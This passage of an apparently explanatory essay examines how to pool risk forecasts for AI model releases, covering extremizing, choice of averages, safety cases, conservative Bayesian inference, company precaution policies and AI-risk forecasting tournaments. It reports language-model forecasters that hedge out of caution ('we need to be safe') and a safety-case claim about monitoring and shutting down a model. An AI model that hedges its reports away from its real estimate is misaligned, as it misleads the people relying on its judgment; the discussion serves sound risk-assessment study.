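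Using the base rate solves this problem only if someone knows the rate. In the example, the company should hold the model if the base rate is below about 3.9% and release it if the rate is higher, but nobody knows the rate for AI releases that precisely. The relevant base rate is also the one the judges started from. If some began at 0.1% and others at 5%, reports of 3% mean that some found the evidence alarming and others reassuring, but the formula treats their reports the same.

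Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, asked how far to push the average when the person doing the pooling knows the base rate, which they call the prior, but not how the judges' evidence overlaps. Their rule works directly on probabilities:

pooled forecast = average + (d − 1) × (average − prior).

They looked for a factor d that would guarantee a good result even in the worst case, provided, roughly, that each additional piece of evidence is worth less the more one already knows. This d is 1.29 for two judges and 1.53 for five, and approaches √3, about 1.73, as the panel grows. It is a compromise between panels whose members all have the same evidence, for which d should be 1, and panels with entirely separate evidence, for which it can be as high as the number of judges.

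For five judges who say 3% and a prior of 1%, the rule gives 4.1%, much less than the 14% from the log-odds formula. This is partly because d is smaller than 2.5 and partly because the rule stretches the gap of two percentage points instead of multiplying the odds. A company with a threshold of 2% would hold the model on either figure, but one with a threshold of 10% would release it at 4.1% and hold it at 14%.

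Neyman and Roughgarden also measured how much it helps to know the prior. They calculated how much someone with all the judges' evidence would improve on the prior, and what share of that improvement each method guarantees. With five judges, plain averaging guarantees 34%, and averaging followed by a push away from the prior guarantees 41%. If the panel doesn't know the prior, no method can guarantee more than 36%. Researching the base rate may therefore help a panel more than finding a better formula.

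No such guarantee is possible when the pieces of evidence are informative only in combination. In their example, two experts each see a random digit, either 0 or 1, and the answer depends on whether the digits match. Neither digit is useful alone, so each expert reports the prior, although together they know the answer. Something similar could happen on a release panel if one judge knows that a model can help plan an attack, another knows that users can remove its safeguards, and neither fact looks alarming alone. The two judges would have to talk to each other, because their probabilities would not reflect the danger.

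### Averaging probabilities or averaging log-odds

The kind of average can matter as much as the factor. Suppose four judges put the risk of a release at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is 2.8%. Averaging the log-odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives 0.3%. With a threshold of 2%, the company would withhold the model if it used the first average and release it if it used the second. The decision also depended on the kind of average for the panel of five whose answers ran from 0.1% to 20%.

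Extremizing would widen the gap between the arithmetic and geometric means, because the first is above a base rate of 1% and the second is below it. With a = 2.5, the arithmetic mean becomes 12% and the geometric mean becomes 0.06%.

Neyman defends the geometric mean with a story about a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives that bed a probability of 0.04% and the other two just under 50% each. A second expert does the same with the second bed. Anyone who listened to both would be almost sure that the monster is under the third. The arithmetic mean gives the third bed only 50%, while the geometric method gives it 95%. Very low probabilities often come from people who have checked something, but they have little effect on the arithmetic mean.

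Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded the research group Epoch AI, made a broader case in *When pooling forecasts, use the geometric mean of odds* (2021). One of his arguments is that it shouldn't matter whether judges update on new evidence before or after their forecasts are pooled. If a test result triples the odds of harm for all four judges, the geometric mean gives the same result either way, but the arithmetic mean gives 7.1% if the judges update first and 7.9% if the panel pools first.

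A defender of the arithmetic mean can answer that the test result should also change how much the panel trusts each judge. The judge who said 10% thought a bad result more likely than the others did, and so now deserves more weight. If the panel adjusts the weights this way, it gets 7.9% in either order.

This answer treats the judges as rival theories, one of which is correct. If the panel thinks the four are equally likely to be right, the probability of harm is the arithmetic mean of their forecasts. Over 400 releases, with each judge right in 100 cases, the company should expect about 11 harmful releases, or 2.8%. If it used the geometric mean, it would expect only one or two.

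The choice had a large effect on one estimate of AI risk. In *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), a writer who posts as Froolow simulated a chain of steps that could lead to an AI catastrophe, using the range of probabilities people had given for each step. The geometric mean of odds for the simulated risks was 1.6%, far below the figures many people in the field were using.

A simplified version shows why the choice of average matters. Suppose that a catastrophe requires two independent steps, and that each step has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with both values equally likely. The overall risk is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The arithmetic mean of these four is 25%, the same result as multiplying the two steps' mean probabilities of 50%. The geometric mean of odds gives 12.5%. Simulating the uncertainty doesn't lower the arithmetic mean when the steps are independent, so the lower figure comes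 entirely from the choice of average. For a company that must decide now, without knowing which of the four cases is real, the chance of catastrophe is 25%.

The philosopher Toby Ord had a different objection to Sevilla's recommendation. Scientists who state tiny probabilities are often reporting the result of a model without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. The geometric mean gives their number as much influence as the same number from a calibrated forecaster, for whom it would reflect a mass of evidence. If the most confident of the four judges said one in a million instead of 0.01%, the geometric mean would fall from 0.3% to 0.1%, while the arithmetic mean would stay at 2.8%.

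The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness. On a panel of four with a threshold of 2%, any judge who reports more than 8% can force the company to hold the model, no matter what the others say. With the geometric mean, one judge at 0.1% can get the model released even if the other three say 5%, because the pooled figure is 1.9%. A developer's own staff are perhaps more likely to give the very low number and outside critics the very high one, so the choice of average also affects whose view prevails.

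Which average is better depends on the panel. If the judges agree on how the harm could happen and have run different tests for it, averaging log-odds is more sensible, and the very low probabilities deserve attention. If they disagree about how AI systems behave in general, as many people who forecast AI catastrophes do, their forecasts are more like rival theories, and the arithmetic mean is easier to defend. The arithmetic mean also seems better when judges give very low probabilities but can't say what they have checked.

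### When the pooled forecast should move back towards the base rate

Lichtendahl and his co-authors explain when a panel should make its average forecast less extreme. They distinguish what everybody knows beforehand, such as the base rate, from what each judge has seen privately and from what all the judges have seen but the decision maker has not. Every judge's report includes the base rate, so an average counts it several times, and extremizing corrects for this. But the average also counts the judges' shared evidence several times, and correcting for that can require making the forecast less extreme.

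In one of their examples, two analysts forecast whether a borrower will default. They start by treating every possible default rate as equally likely, which gives a probability of 50%. Each analyst then sees the outcomes of two earlier loans. One saw two defaults and forecasts 75%, and the other saw one default and forecasts 50%. If these were four different loans, three of the four ended in default, and the right pooled forecast is 67%. This is further from 50% than the average of the two forecasts, 62.5%, so the decision maker should make the average more extreme.

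Now suppose that both analysts saw one of the same loans. The first analyst saw only defaults, so the shared loan must be the one default that the second analyst saw. Together they saw only three loans, two of which ended in default, and the right forecast is 60%. The decision maker should move the average back towards 50%, even though the two reports have not changed.

For equally well-informed judges, Lichtendahl and colleagues also show how quickly the case for extremizing weakens as their evidence becomes more correlated. In one version of their model, the weights on n judges add up to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between different judges' evidence. This total works much like a. For five judges, it is 5 if the evidence is uncorrelated, 2.5 if the correlation is 0.25, and only about 1.2 if the correlation is 0.8. A panel that uses a = 2.5 is in effect assuming that its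 members have seen largely different evidence, and it is far from clear that judges of AI risk have.

Lichtendahl and colleagues fitted their method to two large sets of real forecasts made by computer models. In one, three statistical models predicted defaults on about a million American home loans that the mortgage company Fannie Mae acquired in 2007, and in the other they predicted which of 73,000 used cars would be defective. In both studies, the best-fitting method moved the average away from the base rate in about 80% of cases and toward it in the rest. The gain in accuracy was small. For the home loans, the average penalty on a logarithmic score, where lower is better, fell from 0.2347 for the simple average to 0.2327.

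These results favour extremizing in general, but the fitting required tens of thousands of known outcomes. The harm was also fairly common, with base rates of 8.5% for the loans and 12.3% for the cars.

### Language models that hedge

AI systems can now make forecasts, and some of them drift towards 50%, which a simple correction can reduce. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater that matched human superforecasters on ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions. Several copies of a language model each search the news and produce a forecast. A supervising model then looks for disagreements between the copies and searches again to resolve them.

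Alur and colleagues found that the language models hedged. When the right probability was around 85%, they often gave something like 60%, and even when the outcome was certain, they often stopped at 95%. One typical justification was that "unexpected things might happen, and we need to be safe". Alur and colleagues suspect that the hedging comes from the stage of training in which developers reward models for answers that people like.

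Their remedy was Platt scaling, which here means multiplying the log-odds of the combined forecast by a constant. They proved that applying it to an average of log-odds is identical to the extremizing formula above. A single forecast had a Brier score of 0.1182, and a simple average of ten forecasts scored 0.1140. Scaling that average with a constant of √3 improved the score to 0.1076, a larger gain than averaging had produced. When they fitted the constant to a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, still better than with no correction.

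Extremizing has a different justification when the forecasts come from copies of one model. Ten copies may have much the same evidence and blind spots, so the argument from separate information is weaker than it is for ten people. Extremizing can still help by correcting the copies' shared tendency to forecast too close to 50%. But as Alur and colleagues point out, it only works if the original forecasts are mostly on the right side of 50%, because it makes the others worse.

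*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) later applied the same constant to the average forecasts of another language-model system, but the Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The forecasts also became less consistent. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and the squared error on this check rose by 61%. This is predictable, because near 50% the correction multiplies any gap between two forecasts by about 1.7. The system may have hedged less than the earlier one, or the questions may have been different. Either way, a constant that improves one system's forecasts can make another's worse, so a company would have to check it again whenever it changed the model.

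Neyman and Roughgarden derived the constant √3 for very large panels and for movement away from a known prior. Alur and colleagues apply it to movement away from 50%. This worked on their questions, and the largest gains came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%.

A release panel usually works with much lower probabilities. If a language model puts the risk of a release at 3%, the correction lowers it to 0.24%, and a company with a 2% threshold goes ahead. If 3% was right, the change worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0008, so a few such errors would barely change a benchmark's average score, even though each one reversed a decision.

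## The case for putting caution into the risk judgment itself

A forecasting panel releases a model unless the risk looks too high. In industries such as nuclear power, by contrast, the operator must show that a system is safe enough before running it, and safety engineers count any gap in that argument as part of the risk.

Suppose a developer runs no tests. A panel that knows nothing about the new model would put its risk at the base rate, which was 1% in the invented record, and a 2% threshold would allow its release. If the developer carries the burden of proof, it must hold the model. Defenders of this rule point out that the developer can learn more about the model than anyone else and gains the most from releasing it. If it could release the model without testing, it would have little reason to look for problems. Before the space shuttle Challenger's fatal launch in 1986, managers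 in effect reversed the burden of proof and left engineers to prove that flying was unsafe.

### How a safety case is built

The usual way to meet the burden is a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They use the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which requires an argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for a chatbot with strict filters therefore doesn't cover the same model once anyone can download it.

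In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) expanded part of an existing outline of a safety case for an AI model. The top claim is that deploying the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet, so part of the case is a claim that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days.

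This claim depends on three smaller ones: that monitoring detects the attack within a day, that staff revise the safety case within five days, and that the company shuts the model down within one more day. It also assumes that each step follows the last without delay, and the safety case states this assumption so that reviewers can question it. Evidence such as a successful shutdown drill supports the smaller claims.

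Engineers call a challenge to any part of this structure a defeater. Some defeaters contradict a claim directly, such as a past attack that went unnoticed for a month. Others cast doubt on the evidence, such as signs that the drill's records are unreliable. A reviewer can also accept that the drill went well but deny that it supports the claim, because staff who follow the protocol in a drill may not do so under pressure.

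Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby helped to develop. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), calls for arguments whose conclusions follow from their premises with as few leaps as possible, and for a record of the challenges that the developer has answered. If an objection, or "defeater", is unresolved, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. A forecaster who heard that staff might ignore the shutdown protocol might raise their risk estimate from 1% to 1.5%, but under Assurance 2.0 the same objection blocks the whole case until someone refutes it, changes the system or explicitly accepts the remaining doubt.

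The method also measures how much each piece of evidence contributed. If engineers were 95% sure of a claim before a test and 96% sure afterwards, little of their confidence comes from the test. One measure of a test's weight is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A second test adds most when its result would be unlikely, given the first result, unless the claim were true, so running nearly the same test twice adds little.

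### How much confidence a safety case earns

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby assess an assurance case by its logic, its probability, how well it survives challenges, and the risks that remain. For the probability, engineers estimate their confidence in each part and combine the estimates. If the parts are independent and the claim needs all of them, engineers can multiply the estimates. They can also add up their doubts about each part and subtract the total from 100%, which gives a lower bound on confidence even if the parts are not independent.

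Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on the seven-day claim, which had seven parts once they counted the assumptions. They used illustrative figures of 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence behind the three smaller claims, along with further doubts about the assumptions. Multiplying the confidences gave about 20% for the whole claim. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the lower bound on confidence was zero. To be 95% confident in the whole claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every part. The researchers expected this to be extremely difficult, and the seven-day claim is only a small part of a full case.

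A claim can be false without any harm occurring, so 95% confidence in it doesn't mean a 5% chance of harm. If the shutdown takes nine days instead of the claimed seven, for example, there may be no attack during that time. Barrett and colleagues distinguish the probability stated in a claim from confidence in the argument for it. A decision maker needs both numbers, because a developer can make a strong claim, such as "no cyber risk", with low confidence, or a weaker one, such as "less than a 1% chance of losses above $1 billion", with higher confidence.

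Many engineers distrust these calculations. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) knew of little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually showed one example with a plausible answer, without an experiment or a historical test, and some techniques could produce implausible answers. In later interviews that Barrett and colleagues describe, 13 of 19 practitioners viewed such methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

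Bloomfield and Rushby expected their own method to escape most of this criticism because engineers check the logic before calculating anything. They still advised against taking the final figure at face value and recommended using it mainly to compare arguments or find weak points. Their later paper, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), proposes a new method that they describe as "simple, systematic and sound". Whether it gives accurate numbers for AI systems still needs to be tested.

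### Conservative Bayesian inference

Another approach requires much less from the assessor and uses worst-case assumptions for the rest. It grew partly out of the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The reactor's software was supposed to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it had to shut the reactor down. Experts couldn't agree on whether the evidence was strong enough to show this. A review of the whole plant then found that a limit of one failure in 1,000 would suffice, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. The regulators accepted the weaker figure.

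Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, describe some of the reasoning at the time. People were reasonably confident in the 1-in-10,000 figure, so they thought it safe to claim 1 in 1,000 and treat that as true. Bishop and colleagues ask when such a step is justified.

Suppose an assessor is 1 − x sure that the risk is no higher than y, and will say nothing more. The worst case consistent with this statement has two parts. If the assessor is right, the risk is as high as the statement allows, which is y. If the assessor is wrong, harm is certain. The overall probability of harm is then at most

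(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

If an assessor is 99% sure that a model's risk is below 0.1%, then x = 0.01 and y = 0.001. The worst case is about 1.1%, so a panel with a 2% threshold can release the model. If the assessor is only 95% sure of the same claim, the worst case is about 5.1% and the panel must hold the model back.

The result can never be lower than x. Even an assessor who claims that a model has no risk must be at least 98% sure to get below a 2% threshold. At a threshold of 0.2%, an assessor who claims a risk below 0.1% would need 99.9% confidence. Bishop and colleagues give a similar example: to support a claim of one failure in 1,000, an assessor needs 99.91% confidence that the rate is no more than one in 10,000. They concluded that the method was too conservative to be useful when it rested on prior beliefs alone.

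An honest forecast that allows for faulty tests can be far lower than the conservative figure. If the model's risk is 5% when the tests are wrong, the 95% assessor's overall figure is about 0.35%, and the panel can release the model. The panel should hold it only if the risk when the tests are wrong is above about 38%. Conservative inference sets that risk at 100% because the assessor hasn't given one. The argument for this is strongest when nobody can defend a smaller number.

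Evidence of safe use makes the method much less severe. A system that always fails cannot pass a trial, so after one success the worst case is no longer certain failure. Bishop and colleagues calculated the new worst case for an assessor who initially claimed that the risk of failure was below 0.05% per trial.

| Trials without a failure | 90% sure at first | 95% sure at first | 99% sure at first |
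|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 1.05% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0.30% |
| 5 | 0.76% | 0.40% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 0.13% | 0.088% | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.052% | 0.050% |

The method always puts the assessor's belief at the least favourable point, so the worst case never falls below the original 0.05%, however long the system works, unless the assessor thinks the system might have no faults at all. With a 50% belief that it has none and the same 99% confidence in the claim, 1,000 trials bring the worst case down to about 0.019%.

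For the assessor who was 95% sure that the risk was below 0.1%, the same calculation lowers the worst case from 5.1% to about 1.4% after one harmless trial, enough to turn a hold into a release. For AI, this change probably comes too easily, because the calculation assumes that the trial represents real use and that observers would notice any failure. A month of access for vetted researchers would satisfy neither assumption if the harm came from a criminal who hid the model's role. A previous model's harmless release would count as a trial only if the two models had the same risk.

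### Precaution in AI company policies

AI companies already use a form of the burden of proof. Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a specified level of dangerous ability. It also requires them if the company hasn't yet determined that the model is far enough below the threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter safeguards Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 to make the model harder to steal and harder to misuse for catastrophic harm.

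Anthropic said at the time that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections, though it had ruled out the need for the next level up. Its policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution", and it said it might relax the protections if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. According to the system card, OpenAI treated the product as having High capability in biology and chemistry, which triggered extra safeguards. It did so even though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the ability that defines High capability.

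Both companies released their systems. Out of caution, they added safeguards, which burdened them much less than holding back the systems would have. Anthropic reported only a moderate increase in computing costs and accepted that its filters might occasionally block legitimate requests.

The cost-loss model can explain such decisions without any exaggeration of risk. If C = 1 and L = 50 again, and safeguards cost 0.1 and prevent half the expected loss, then safeguards are worth adding when the risk is above 0.4%, and holding back the AI model is better only when the risk is above 3.6%. A panel that put the risk at 1% would release the model with safeguards. A defender of honest forecasts could therefore recommend everything that Anthropic and OpenAI did.

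Anthropic also kept its judgment of the model's risk separate from its choice of safeguards. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused about the difference between a model that had reached Level 3 and one that Anthropic treated as if it had. The safeguards are the same, but a regulator can learn from the second description that the evidence is unsettled. If Anthropic had announced only that the model was over the threshold, nobody outside the company could have known whether this was a finding or a precaution.

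The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes a safety margin a formal part of the decision. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to define in advance which risks they will accept, include a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. The margin must allow for the possibility that a model's abilities improve after the assessment, that tests miss some of what the model can do, and that people get around its safeguards. Companies must explain their margins to the EU's AI Office, but the code doesn't specify how large they should be.

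Setting the criteria first is ordinary practice in other industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in standard risk management, organisations decide during planning how to judge whether a risk is acceptable, before anyone analyses the risk. If a company chooses its margin after seeing the results, it can choose one that the model passes.

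DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for letting anyone download its models, published a summary of its AI risk management policy on 3 December 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists four areas of concern: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The file was gone from DeepSeek's website by the next day, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), whose article *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported the details from copies users had saved.

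DeepSeek sorts its models into three levels in each area. A model is at L1 if it is below the strongest open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download), and DeepSeek can release it after routine checks. A model is at L2 if it equals or exceeds that model but is behind the leading models in the area, and it needs further analysis against fixed red lines. A model is at L3 if it equals or exceeds the leading reference model. DeepSeek will publish an L3 model's files only if the analysis shows a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and it must document that margin internally.

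The policy requires every model intended for download to be tested without the filters that protect DeepSeek's own online service, because people who run the files themselves don't get them. This corrects the estimate by measuring the system people will use. The margin is a separate allowance for what the tests may have missed.

The levels depend on what competitors have released, so a model at L3 today could be at L1 in a year without becoming any safer. This is defensible, since a model adds less danger when a stronger one is already available to everyone. But one careless release by any company can also reduce the scrutiny that later models get. And because DeepSeek records its margins internally, outsiders can't tell how much caution a decision included. The ethics committee that oversees the policy is made up of people from DeepSeek's own teams, although it can invite outside experts.

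### When margins compound and estimates disappear

Modest safety margins can combine into a large one when several people each add their own. Suppose a harm requires four things to happen: the model gives useful help, its safeguards fail, someone tries to exploit it, and the attempt succeeds. If each step has a 20% chance given the ones before it, the overall risk is 0.16%. If four teams each estimate one step and double their figure to be safe, the overall estimate rises to 2.6%. The panel then holds back a model whose estimated risk without the margins is less than a tenth of the panel's threshold.

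Carefully calculated margins can compound as well. Suppose an engineer uses the 99% assessor's worst-case figure of 1.1% to estimate the chance of at least one failure in 100 uses, treating the uses as independent. The result is about 67%, but applying the same worst-case reasoning directly to all 100 uses gives only about 10%. In the worst case, the system either fails every time or has a 0.1% risk each time. The 1.1% figure averages these two possibilities, but only one can be true of the system. Bishop and colleagues warn against reusing the figure in this way, because assumptions that are conservative for one question may not be conservative for another.

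Safety case calculations have a related flaw. Every added claim adds some doubt, so a longer case scores lower even if the developer has only spelled out an assumption that a shorter case left unstated. A developer could therefore raise its score by being less thorough. Bloomfield and Rushby let engineers adjust the numbers to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues object that these adjustments are subjective.

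Defenders of the view can reply that not every step needs a margin. The four teams could give honest figures and let the panel add one margin to the result. More evidence also doesn't always mean more doubt, since several independent lines of evidence for the same claim can raise confidence. These are good replies, but defenders who make them concede most of what the advocates of honest forecasts want, because a single, published margin at the end has the same effect as a lower threshold.

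Conservative figures also hide the best estimate, a complaint Nichols and Zeckhauser made about health regulators. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) acknowledges that the assumptions behind a worst case don't represent the assessor's actual beliefs, only beliefs compatible with what the assessor has said. For example, someone who is 99% sure a risk is below 0.1% could have a best estimate as low as 0.001% or as high as 1.1%.

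But a release panel may not need the best estimate. For the 99% assessor, every figure in that range is below the 2% threshold, so the panel can release the model without settling which is right. For the 95% assessor, the range runs from 0.005% to 5.1%, so the panel would hold the model back under the worst-case rule, even though an honest best estimate might support releasing it. If assessors reported the claim and their confidence alongside the worst case, the panel could tell which situation it faced and ask for a best estimate or more tests only when the answer might change the decision.

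Conservative inference seems most useful in AI governance for identifying releases that are acceptable even on a pessimistic reading, so long as the assessor's confidence is justified. It is less helpful when the range of risk estimates crosses the threshold, because the worst case then depends more on what the assessor left out than on the model.

### When a safety case becomes advocacy

A developer that must prove its system safe has a reason to look for evidence that it is safe. The best-known warning is the *Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case missed the danger that destroyed it. Haddon-Cave found that people working on the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for decades, and had treated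 the work as a paperwork exercise.

Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases" that would focus attention on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. They call the underlying problem "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms what its writers already believed.

Feakins and colleagues see a risk of the same thing in AI. Many proposed AI safety cases are written after development and argue that a model is safe because tests at release found no serious problem. In aerospace, they write, engineers base the argument on decisions made throughout the design, and test flights supply only part of the evidence. They also found that one outline safety case gave evidence for its claim of no new cyber risk but no argument connecting that evidence to the claim. They still favour safety cases if developers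 start them early and keep revising them after release.

Barrett and colleagues accept that developers will tend to argue for the conclusion they want. They propose adding opponents whose job is to find flaws, first inside the team, then elsewhere in the company, and finally outside it. They compare this to a trial, where the defence and the prosecution are both biased but their contest can still produce a sound verdict. They also cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One of the reviewers said they found it partly because they were not strongly inclined to confirm that the system was safe.

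The comparison with a trial works only if the opponents can see the evidence. An AI developer can choose its own tests and withhold unflattering results, while outside reviewers may have only a few weeks with the model. But if every unresolved objection blocks a release, an opponent rewarded for objections can always raise another, especially about attacks that nobody has seen. The test in Assurance 2.0 is therefore whether any "credible doubts" remain that could change the decision. A panel that disagrees about the chance of harm will probably also disagree about which doubts are credible.

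## Whether AI risk judges hold separate evidence or share the same errors

Extremizing a panel's average helps if its members hold separate evidence, but not if they have all read the same test results. Many of them may also make the same mistake in the same direction. Averaging doesn't remove a shared error, and extremizing usually makes it worse, unless the error is hedging.

Suppose five judges all put a model's risk at 0.5%, half the base rate of 1%, because the model scored low on the same test of dangerous abilities. The test was poorly designed, and the real risk is 5%. Extremizing the average away from the base rate by a factor of 2.5 lowers it from 0.5% to 0.18%. A company that releases models only when the estimated risk is below 0.2% would hold this model based on the plain average but release it based on the extremized one.

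Companies rarely publish what each member of a release panel thought, so the best evidence comes from studies in which people forecast AI progress and AI catastrophes.

### Four months of argument in 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the participants debated again and submitted new forecasts.

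Participants could earn rewards for accuracy and prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For questions about 2100, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

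If the two groups had held separate evidence and trusted each other, exchanging it should have changed the views of at least one group. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because nobody would check a forecast for 2100 soon enough for them to be embarrassed by a mistake. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Low participation is another possible explanation. Some participants complained afterwards that many people in their groups barely took part, so some evidence may never have been shared.

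The two groups also had different backgrounds. Among the experts, 42% had attended meetups of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them exactly 5%. Experts who knew those estimates, or the people behind them, may have been repeating one opinion. Anchors can affect answers to such questions. In the institute's surveys of the public, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the institute changed the wording and the response format.

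Extremizing with a = 2.5 and 50% as the reference point would widen this disagreement from about 8-fold to nearly 190-fold. The superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 0.00009%, or one in 1.1 million, and the experts' 3% would become 0.017%, or one in 6,000. Averaging the log-odds of the two medians would give 1.1%, and extremizing that average would give 0.0012%. That is about 300 times lower than the original 0.38% from the superforecasters, who were the less worried group.

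Measuring from a base rate doesn't fix the method, because nobody has a base rate for extinction by AI. If the panel assumed 0.1%, the same factor would turn the two medians into 2.8% and 84%, and their odds would again differ nearly 190-fold. The two groups seem more like people with rival theories about the world than witnesses who each saw part of an event. For rival theories, the arithmetic mean, here 1.7%, is easier to defend than any of these numbers.

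### The first outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by September 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The last column shows the superforecasters' probabilities after extremizing from 50%.

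| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters | Superforecasters, extremized (a = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.34% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 0.17% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 3.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.0085% |

The superforecasters' 1-in-43 chance for an event would have become 1 in 12,000. That change would matter to somebody who had to plan for the event, but it barely affects the Brier score, since a forecast of 2.3% already scores 0.95 when the event happens and the worst possible score is 1.

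Both groups sometimes overestimated technological progress instead of underestimating it. They expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than the world achieved in 2024. The two groups erred in the same direction on each topic, but that direction varied between topics, which makes the error hard to correct in advance.

The median of all participants' forecasts was still about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which could happen only if much of the individual error was separate and cancelled out. But the pooled forecasts did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Judges can therefore share an error that remains after averaging has cancelled many of their separate ones.

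The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on catastrophe to trust. Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of each long-term risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. This result neither supports nor discredits the experts' 3% estimate. The questions covered bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so a good overall score may be a poor measure of someone's judgment of AI.

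There was a similar pattern in earlier contests. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins in forecasts of AI test scores that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt followed from 2021 to 2023. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. The forecasting site Metaculus and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, so not everyone made the same mistake.

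### Eleven against eleven

In April and May 2023 the institute tried a smaller and more intensive format to find out why people disagree about AI risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe recruiting 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Because the organisers picked people who disagreed, the size of the gap between the two groups is not evidence about opinion in general.

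The participants spent eight weeks reading, talking on video calls and writing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this movement had little to do with the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take notice after the release of GPT-4.

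Lack of contact is a poor explanation for the disagreement here, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Such stubbornness is not unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with an opponent. Asked whether anyone's beliefs had changed, about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

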